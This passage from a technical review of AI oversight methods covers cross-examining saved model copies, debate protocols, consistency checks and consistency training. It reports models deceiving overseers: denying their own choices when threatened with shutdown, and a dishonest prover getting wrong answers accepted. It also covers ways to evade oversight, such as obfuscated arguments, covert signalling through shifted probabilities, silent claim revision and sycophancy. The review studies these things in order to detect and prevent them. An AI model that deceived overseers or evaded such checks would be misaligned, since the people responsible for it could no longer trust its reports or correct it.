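- **Stock answers.** Beth and Bill could agree beforehand to say "yes" to everything. Putting the question to one of them in the negative might catch them out, but this works only for questions that are easy to reverse. Another commenter replied that Ann could word the question so that "yes" helped her own case.
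- **Lost detail.** In a word-guessing game, a cheat can keep switching to a new secret word that fits all the clues so far. Asking the cheat's partner to name the word could expose this, whereas a yes-or-no question might not.

Another commenter pointed out that Bill might foresee how the debate would go and give the answer Beth would need. A saved copy of an AI system could do the same. It can't see the objection, but it may be able to guess what a hospital analyst is likely to say about a claim that a drug prevents heart attacks. The method works best when several parts of an argument are open to attack and the copy can't tell which one the questioner will choose.

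Barnes and colleagues had a deeper worry, that training AI systems this way might never settle down. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but must also agree with its own saved copies, and the debater, its copies and its opponent are all the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Any rule that teammates could use to coordinate would also occur to their opponents, who could then beat it. The researchers thought the game had no equilibrium for training to reach, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep.

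### Questioning one deployed model

People who use a deployed model usually have no second debater to find its mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares their position to consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and a judge questions it. An overseer can still easily make saved copies of the system, because a conversation with a language model is mostly text. The overseer can delete everything after the disputed claim and start again from there.

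Suppose the drug-trial model says at turn 7 that it only ever meant that the drug lowers blood pressure. The analyst restores the conversation as it stood after turn 3 and runs several copies. Each copy gets the same question: "Does your last message say that fewer patients on the drug had heart attacks, or only that their blood pressure fell?" The analyst should vary the order of the options, since the copies might tend to pick the first one, and should leave out the figures from the later objection.

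If the copies answer that the sentence was about heart attacks, the model's account at turn 7 is probably wrong. If the model had openly withdrawn the claim instead, its account of its earlier claim would match the copies' answers.

Several copies are better than one because a model's output is partly random. If each copy gives the original reading with probability p, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is

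1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.6 and five copies, the probability is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by honest systems. Suppose a model did mean blood pressure all along, but each copy has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the sentence or the question. The chance that at least one of five copies gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent, so an analyst who treated any disagreement as proof would wrongly accuse the honest model almost a quarter of the time.

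Requiring more than one copy to contradict the model reduces this risk at a modest cost.

| Copies out of five that must contradict the model | Real shifts detected (p = 0.6) | False alarms (5% error per copy) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99% | 23% |
| At least two | 91% | 2% |
| At least three | 68% | 0.1% |

The OpenAI team's rule, which let a debater ask a question about ten times and quote the best answer, is risky for the same reason. If each copy of an honest debater has a 5 per cent chance of giving a bad answer, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten copies will give one. An overseer should therefore keep all the answers and report how many copies gave each one.

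These figures are based on the optimistic assumption that the copies err independently. The copies are the same model reading the same text, so a confusing question may mislead all of them. If the overseer turns off the randomness in the model's output, five copies are little better than one.

Putting the same question to copies taken from the end of the conversation also helps. If the early copies answer "heart attacks" and the late ones answer "blood pressure", something in between changed how the model interprets its own sentence. If both groups are split between the two answers in the same way, the sentence was probably unclear from the start.

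*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a strict version of this comparison to detect answers that a model doesn't believe. The researchers asked each multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and kept it only if all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, and counted a switch as deceptive. A model that gave its usual answer 90 per cent of the time would pass the first stage on only about 35 per cent of questions, so this filter removes most of the unsteady answers that cause false alarms. Calling every switch deceptive is more debatable, because a hint can also persuade a model that the new answer is right, but an overseer can use the filter without making that assumption.

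### When honest copies disagree

Copies of a model may contradict one another because there was never a settled meaning for them to report. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested this with games in which the model has to think of something and keep it secret. In Hangman, the model chooses a word and the other player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers split the conversation into branches. They asked the model to reveal its word in one branch, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest.

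Four open models passed only 2 to 12 per cent of the time when their reasoning traces were deleted between turns, as they are in ordinary chat systems. In a second game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, they passed 2 to 26 per cent of the time. Some models tended to deny every candidate, while others confirmed several.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can avoid the problem. Suppose the player knows that the word has four letters and ends in "zz". The model's secret word could be "jazz" or "fuzz", but the visible conversation is the same either way. A copy that sees only that conversation is equally likely to answer yes to "jazz" in both cases, so it can't be reliably right in both.

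The remedy was to let the four models keep their private reasoning traces. They then passed 82 to 98 per cent of the Hangman games, but only 16 to 82 per cent of the patient games. A short private note that the model updated every turn worked about as well or better in most cases. An overseer who saves copies should therefore save the reasoning trace along with the conversation wherever the provider allows it, because a copy without the trace has to guess at the earlier reasoning.

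A claim in a report is easier to recover than a secret word, because the model wrote it down. But the dispute is often about something the wording leaves open. If copies give different meanings for "the drug is effective", the model may never have had a single meaning for it. An argument that needs "effective" to mean the same thing throughout then fails, even though the different answers are not evidence of dishonesty.

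Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used branching to look for deliberate denial. Models played a version of Twenty Questions in which they chose an object from a list of three to five. Every reply had to name the chosen object in a separate field, so the copies had a record of the choice and didn't need to guess. The researchers then ran one branch for each object still possible, asking, "Is your selected object this one?" A model that said no in every branch must have denied its own choice.

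None of the three models did this under the plain rules. When told that a "yes" would lose the game, they did it at most 1.3 per cent of the time. When also told that losing meant being shut down immediately, Gemini 2.5 Flash did it 26.7 per cent of the time and Qwen3-235B 42 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. A denial in any single branch would have looked like an ordinary answer about an object the model hadn't chosen, so it could be detected only by comparing branches.

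The percentages are rough because each came from about 300 games that reused the same ten lists in different orders, and 120 of those games used a single list of planets. The measure also misses cases where a model denies its real choice and says yes to another object. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the method will stay useful longer than the results.

### Consistency checks across separate conversations

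Researchers have also used separate questioning to look for factual errors. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model cross-examine another. The examiner received a claim, asked questions about it, followed up on the answers for up to five rounds, and then decided whether the claim was correct. In one case, a model had named Hera as the Greek god of marriage but answered "Hymenaeus" when the examiner asked who the god of marriage was.

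In tests on four sets of factual questions, GPT-3 examined its own claims three times and went with the majority. It caught 71 to 78 per cent of its false claims, compared with 18 to 23 per cent when the researchers just asked whether it was sure. About four in five of the claims it rejected were false. But the tests did not use saved copies. As in a courtroom cross-examination, the model under examination had access to the earlier questions and answers, so it could keep its answers consistent.

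Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked each question separately. To test systems whose answers nobody could verify, they looked for sets of answers that couldn't all be right. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. A model that breaks this rule has made a mistake, even if nobody can say which forecast is wrong.

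The researchers scored each inconsistency in the models' forecasts from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of cases that scored above 0.2.

| Check | What consistency requires | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest doesn't fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
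| Bayes' rule | The chances of two events fit the chances of each given the other | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the paraphrase failures. Better models were more consistent, but even strong ones could still be inconsistent. The chess program Leela, which plays far above human level, sometimes changed its estimate of who was winning when researchers rotated the board in positions where rotation makes no difference.

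Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its negation failures fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent and its Bayes' rule failures from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent. Training a system against such checks may likewise teach it to pass the ones it faces without making it more consistent in general.

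*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extended the list of rules. One of them is a numerical version of the entailment test. If P entails Q, then P can't be more probable than Q. The analyst could ask one copy how likely it is that the drug prevents heart attacks in all patients, and ask another how likely it is that the drug prevents them in patients over 80. If the first probability is higher, the answers conflict, even though they don't contradict each other in words. This could reveal a weakening that a contradiction detector would miss, provided the overseer asks several copies each question to allow for random variation.

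### A falsehood that stays the same

All these methods detect differences between answers, so a system that gives the same false answer every time will pass. Cohen and colleagues found this when they read 96 of their examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had supported it with further false answers. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked how many corners an octahedron has, it repeated that there were eight and added that three edges meet at each. Both details are true of a cube, so the model had apparently confused the two shapes, which kept its answers consistent with each other.

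Asking different models can help with mistakes of this kind. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, compared each sentence of an answer with several models' answers to reworded versions of the question. On 847 questions, the method's F1 for identifying answers with factual errors was 65.1 per cent, compared with 62.0 per cent when the comparison answers came from one model. The gain is small, and the full method still missed almost half of the faulty answers. Models trained on similar text may share misconceptions.

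A different model also can't replace a saved copy when the dispute is about meaning. It can assess whether the drug prevents heart attacks or give its own reading of the sentence, but it has no special access to what the first model meant.

Consistent lying is harder to deal with than consistent error, because a system could learn to lie consistently to get through cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues accept that a dishonest debater may answer consistently, but argue that it then has to defend one fixed position, and an opponent who understands the subject can find the flaw. In the drug trial, if all five copies say that the sentence was about heart attacks, the model is committed to that claim, and the analyst can use the counts of nine and ten as evidence against it. If the analyst had no figures and no way to get them, the same five answers would establish what the model was claiming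 but give no reason to believe it.

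## What questioning protocols can and cannot guarantee

When all the saved copies of a system agree, the overseer knows what the system claims and can start looking for a mistake. Barnes and Christiano found that a skilled opponent may fail to find one. In their experiments, dishonest debaters could often build an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Such a debater can win without breaking a commitment or changing the meaning of a word.

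### A flaw that nobody can find

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Two debaters argue about whether it has any smaller factors. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, so the honest debater runs one and argues:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it reports that a number has smaller factors.
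3. The test reports this for RSA-2048, so RSA-2048 has smaller factors.

The dishonest debater chooses a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has no smaller factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 must be false, but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell would be able to find a factor by halving the range about 1,000 times, but finding a factor is far harder than showing that one exists. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest argument must be wrong and that nobody can say which. Splitting the steps into smaller ones doesn't help the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

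Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that mistakes in a short proof are easy to find and factors of a huge number are not. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then count in the proof's favour. The physics questions in their experiments were harder. As far as they could tell, a debater could write an obfuscated argument for every one of them by following a recipe:

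- Pick a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
- Make sure that the smaller claim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
- Defend the smaller claim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost any answer. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning a saved copy won't reveal them.

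Honest arguments were long too, so length is not a sign of dishonesty. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. At the ends of the branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson, because they rely on concepts and instincts gained from experience.

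### Disputing one step of a computation

Theorists responded by restricting the arguments that debaters may use. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024, the debaters argue about a computation that both can carry out. Suppose the drug-trial model counts heart attacks by reading 800 patient files, and deciding whether a file describes a heart attack takes human judgement. A second model reads the same files. If it classifies file 212 differently, it challenges the first model's classification, and a doctor reads only that file.

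*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes the version of debate for computations whose steps have uncertain results. Each step produces a 0 or a 1. Debater A claims that the computation will probably answer yes, and debater B disputes this.

1. A states the probability that the next result is 1.
2. Each debater contributes a random number. The two numbers and A's probability together determine the result, so neither debater can choose it.
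3. B accepts the step, or stops the debate to dispute A's probability.
4. After a dispute, the judge repeats that one step many times and rules against A if the stated probability was off by more than a set margin. If B never objects, the judge accepts the last result as the answer.

The paper calls this "cross-examination", but it doesn't use saved copies. It also doesn't address changes of meaning, because every step has an exact definition from the start.

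An honest debater can find a false step by redoing the work, so nobody can hide a flaw in this kind of argument. But the debaters have to do all the work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that divides into q parts, each of which divides into q more, and so on for d levels. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the debaters' work would grow as q^d. With q = 90 and d = 3, they would have 729,000 items to check.

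### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which covers a broader class of claims that debaters can break into smaller and smaller parts. If the argument is stable, meaning that its conclusion holds despite small errors in the parts, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. Li and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the protocol can still fail on a particular one. They also note that although the honest critic can beat any dishonest strategy, how it does so may depend on that strategy in complicated ways.

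Their own protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of claims without either weakness. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts and states which are true. Her opponent, Bob, wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the parts. Otherwise, he picks one part at random and they repeat the process on it. At the lowest level, a person judges one small claim.

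Suppose Alice claims that most of the 90 papers on a subject support a statistical assumption, and identifies 60 that do. If most of the 90 don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 15 of her 60. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a paper she is wrong about if he picks one of the 60 at random.

Li and colleagues extend this to other arguments with a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each part of an argument gets a weight, chosen so that any set of mistakes large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight for all the parts that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 60 papers gets a weight of 1/15, so ρ is 4. Bob picks each part with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ, so if Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking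 a part she is wrong about.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a mistake if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 papers agree, and she needs a majority | 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and she needs a majority | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
| All 90 steps of a proof must be right | 90 | At least 1 in 90 |

With d levels, the chance that one debate exposes a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 64 for three levels and a ρ of 4. An honest Alice with a true claim wins every time, so a single loss exposes a false claim. An overseer who ran the debate 191 times would catch a false claim at least 95 per cent of the time, but would need 191 human judgements.

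Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for it. When every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgements. In the example, 95 per cent accuracy requires at least 58 judgements.

The protocol achieves this by penalising fragile arguments. If the rules set a maximum ρ of 10, an honest Alice whose proof needs all 90 steps loses immediately, even if every step is right. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for arguments whose steps depend on fuzzy human judgement. The guarantee also weakens as the number of levels grows. Each claim in the RSA argument splits into two halves that must both be right, so ρ is only 2, but after 1,000 splits the guaranteed chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 2^1000.

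One comparison in the drug trial is also fragile. There were nine heart attacks in one group and ten in the other, so two misread files could reverse which group had more.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debater can follow the rules, win with a true claim and still use the debate to communicate something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater could show that the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which the debate was not about.

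The paper proves a version of this for doubly-efficient debate, in the case where one debater is trying to reveal the answer to some other yes-or-no question. The debater shifts each probability it states by a small amount Δ, upwards for yes and downwards for no. Its opponent estimates the same probabilities from random samples and must therefore tolerate small differences, so a small enough shift hardly affects who wins. But the information revealed accumulates over T steps, growing at least in proportion to Δ²T before levelling off.

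In the paper's partial remedy, the opponent can also object to the average error over the last W steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, so averaging over 100 steps can expose a steady push about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable from a single step. A debater who pushes at least that hard then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60 per cent. However, the judge has to check more steps.

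These results measure the information in the transcript, which a reader might not notice or believe. The effect could still be strong in ordinary language. For example, the drug-trial model might win a debate on whether the drug lowers blood pressure by choosing true evidence that also suggests fewer heart attacks. The model would never have claimed that the drug prevents heart attacks, so its commitment store would contain nothing to retract.

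### Checking a claim that cannot change

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol for a person questioning a single model. The model's claim stays the same throughout a review. If the model revises it, a new review begins, and the checks already passed no longer count.

In the paper's main example, an organiser tests a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the same speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the claim fails regardless of the model's further answers.

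The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/r, where

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. The organiser accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it after a single failed check or when the allotted rounds run out.

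The paper proves that the organiser will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. The guarantee for true claims is weaker. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, the organiser will accept a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed, so each extra check gives the claim another chance to fail.

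Suppose the drug-trial model claims that all 1,000 figures in its results table match the trial's records, and the analyst correctly checks 29 of them, chosen at random.

- If 100 of the figures are wrong, the chance that all 29 checks miss them is 0.9^29, or about 4.7 per cent.
- If one figure is wrong, the chance that the 29 checks find it is 1 − 0.999^29, or about 2.9 per cent.

Passing 29 checks is good evidence that fewer than a tenth of the figures are wrong, but almost no evidence for the model's claim that all of them are right. An analyst who accepts the model's claim after 29 checks has substituted the weaker claim for it, which is the same kind of shift they were trying to detect in the model.

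The analyst would need 2,995 passed checks to accept the strong claim with δ at 5 per cent, because random draws can repeat. Checking every figure once would be quicker. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who does each check correctly with probability 0.9. The organiser would need 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only a fifth of them were random and the rest followed up on the conversation. Even with 20 checks, that reliability would guarantee a true claim only a 12 per cent chance of acceptance.

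Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing any error. In matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third, a person can test the result using a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong result fails the test at least half the time, wherever the error is. The paper compares five such tests with one complete recalculation, for the same total effort and a δ of 5 per cent. The five tests accept a false claim at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a true claim at least 91 per cent of the time. The recalculation could accept a false claim up to 6.2 per cent of the time, because the paper assumes that a person gets it right only about 94 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured how reliably people do either task.

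The guarantee also requires that the claim be definitely true or false, that the list of requirements cover everything the claim implies, and that c hold even if the model presents the records in a confusing way. The analyst could meet the first two conditions for a results table, but it is hard to see what list of small requirements would cover "The drug prevents heart attacks."

### Accepting only unrevised answers

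*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a looser procedure with language models in both roles. One model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, the verifier, can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. The exchange usually has a limit of 12 turns. The procedure treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

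The table compares the accuracy of those answers with that of all the others. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are harder. The GPQA results come from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, and the HLE results come from Sedoc and colleagues.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Accepted without revision | All others |
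|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The first row may be optimistic, because Sedoc and colleagues give a lower figure of 84.2 per cent for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA, with the verifier accepting more answers. In the last row, the answers that survived questioning were less accurate than the rest, although the difference could just about be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

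*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports tests with a dishonest prover. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. Sonnet had not revised any of these 30 answers, so they all passed as reliable. The protocol's formal guarantee doesn't cover these tests, because Haiku chose its own questions and made no random checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

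An overseer can improve on this signal by combining it with repeated sampling. Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet answer each GPQA question eight times independently. On 12 questions, all eight answers agreed but were wrong, and the questioning procedure did not rate the answer as reliable on eight of those 12. On the 107 questions where both methods rated the answer as reliable, it was right 96.3 per cent of the time.

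### Debate and consultancy in experiments

Early experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy. The debaters and consultants could read the text, but the judges couldn't. The judges were more accurate with debate, and many of their errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

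In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues reported similar results that year when the judge lacked information the debaters had. But in other tests, where the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable, debate could do worse than having a model answer the question directly.

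These comparisons also made consultancy look especially bad because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant that could choose its own answer would presumably be wrong less often. The advantage debaters get from access to a text may not carry over to other disputes. They can quote a passage the judge hasn't seen, but that won't help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

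### Letting the experts change their answers

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied judges who lacked skill rather than information. They collected 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions in which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In a second condition, the models looked for the exact source of their disagreement, and each turn either kept their answer or openly adopted the other's. A third condition gave the judge two independent arguments without discussion.

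| Condition | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Experts who may revise | 62.1% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50 per cent on average. Debate therefore gave these judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, no net help in deciding which expert to believe.

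With revision allowed, the experts ended up agreeing in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The improvement from allowing revision therefore did not come from better judging, because the judge was mostly approving whatever the experts had settled on. An overseer who knew which expert in each pair was better, and always accepted that expert's answer, would have scored 64.6 per cent.

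The experts also talked each other out of right answers. When GPT-4o held the right answer, it switched to the wrong one about 86 per cent of the time. The other model had given it an argument, so this isn't strictly capitulation. The protocol does at least make every change explicit, so an overseer can see which expert gave way and after which argument.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and they accept that a dishonest one could exploit either protocol. Allowing revision also helped only when the judge was weak. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over debate for the weakest judges but lowered it by about 3 points for stronger ones.

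### Arguing against a belief

Debate is supposed to work because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In most experiments, though, "lying" means arguing for an answer the researchers know is wrong, whether or not the debater believes it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' views on moral and political questions before having them debate. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept only the 145 of 300 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording.

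The models won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the arguments against that model's view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold may produce more elaborate arguments. An overseer who grades each argument for quality could therefore reward the side the model rejects.

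Some evidence suggests that models argue better for what they believe, but the judge's own views could also explain it. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates and usually chose the same side of a given question, whichever models were debating. If the debaters' views resembled Haiku's, they would have won more often when arguing for those views, even if they argued no better. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

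Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides without the description. A model that knows the judge's opinion may therefore abandon its own before questioning begins. An overseer who wants to know what the model thinks can avoid this by recording its answer before revealing anything about the judge.

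## Training systems to stand by a claim or correct it openly

A developer can try to train a model not to shift its claims by rewarding some responses to objections and penalising others. Such training makes high-scoring responses more common, so the result depends on how each response is scored.

Suppose the drug-trial model's claim about heart attacks is wrong and the analyst raises a valid objection. In an invented scoring scheme, the model earns 10 points if it ends on a correct claim, 4 if it ends on a summary too vague to be wrong, and nothing if it ends on a wrong claim. It loses 3 points for admitting a mistake, because graders may mark down an answer that needed correcting. The developer can also deduct 10 points for changing a claim. Open retractions are always visible, but a detector catches only some silent revisions. The table gives the average scores.

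| Response | No penalty for changes | Every change penalised, 80% of silent ones caught | Only undeclared changes penalised, 80% caught | Only undeclared changes penalised, 20% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revise it silently | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Retract it openly and correct it | 7 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| Stay vague from the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a penalty, a model scores highest by revising its claim silently. If every change is penalised, open retraction scores lowest, so the model does better by defending a claim it knows is wrong. Vagueness scores highest under this penalty, but the model has to choose it before any objection arrives. With these numbers, the model scores better by being vague about any claim that is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong.

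Penalising only undeclared changes favours open retraction if the detector is good enough. If c is the cost of admitting a mistake, P the penalty and d the share of silent revisions caught, retracting openly pays better than revising silently when

d × P > c.

Here the detector has to catch more than 30 per cent of shifts. A developer could make up for a weak detector with a larger penalty, but that would also make false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 100 points and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a model would lose 5 points on average each time it honestly reworded a claim. It might learn to repeat itself word for word or to say very little.

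Scoring a corrected mistake below a right answer is also useful. If the corrected mistake scored higher, a model could gain by planting errors and withdrawing them. The table applies only when the objection is valid. Rewarding retraction after every objection would train the model to capitulate, so the grader has to know whether the objection was valid.

### Holding the answer constant

One way to discourage capitulation is to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user has suggested one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Each training pair has a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt, which adds that the user likes a particular wrong answer. The researchers compared two methods:

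- **Matching the output.** The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give the same response, word for word, to the wrapped prompt.
- **Matching the internal state.** They train the model so that its internal state on the wrapped prompt resembles its original state on the clean one. They compare the states only over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share.

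The model supplies its own target in both cases, so nobody has to write example answers that go out of date. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on a separate set of questions.

| Model | Before training | Output matched | Internal state matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
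| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points, and Gemini, which started well ahead, by about 3 at most. But the user's suggestion came with the question, before the model had claimed anything, so these results provide little evidence about whether the models would stand by a claim when challenged. The users were also always wrong, in both training and testing, so a model that had learned to reject every suggestion would have scored just as well.

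The method also assumes the model behaves well on clean prompts, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They made models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Training them to match internal states increased this sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 18.8 percentage points across all 20. Matching outputs increased it by 10 points on average, though the direction varied more between runs. Across several other forms of consistency training, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a Llama model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions and hardly changed in the version that had. A developer should therefore deal with sycophancy before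 training for consistency, and test for it again afterwards.

Training a model to reproduce its whole response to a clean prompt can also encourage silent revision, because that response never mentions the user's suggestion and so training penalises mentioning it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that, when a misleading cue still changed the answer, both models they tested mentioned the cue much less often after output matching. An overseer reading the replies would have had less warning that something had swayed the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the training also increased the effect of the only cue spread over several turns, which is the setting closest to a challenge.

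Their alternative rewards the model for how often it picks the suggested answer and leaves the rest of the reply alone. The researchers sample many replies to the clean and wrapped prompts. If p is the share of wrapped replies that pick the suggested answer and q is the share of clean ones, each wrapped reply earns

−(p − q)(T − p),

where T is 1 if that reply picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose p is 40 per cent and q is 5 per cent. A reply that follows the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. The reward shrinks to nothing as the two rates converge. This reduced the influence of unfamiliar cues at least as well as output matching did, and the models mostly kept mentioning them. (GPT-OSS-20B did mention the cue used in training less often.) It needed only 64 training questions, but 256 sampled replies for each.

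Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied consistency training to longer conversations in which a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers up to 20 times without giving a reason. Output matching almost eliminated replies that sounded distressed, while three methods that matched internal states made them more common. These results measure the tone of the replies, not whether the model stood by its correct answers.

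### When resistance blocks correction

Several studies have found that training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. Ma and colleagues trained four small models on pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid. One set of pairs taught them to keep right answers under pressure, and another taught them to correct wrong answers when given a reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, the pressure training made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to give up right answers, by 32.9 percentage points, but also less likely to correct wrong answers after reading a note, by 53.7 points.

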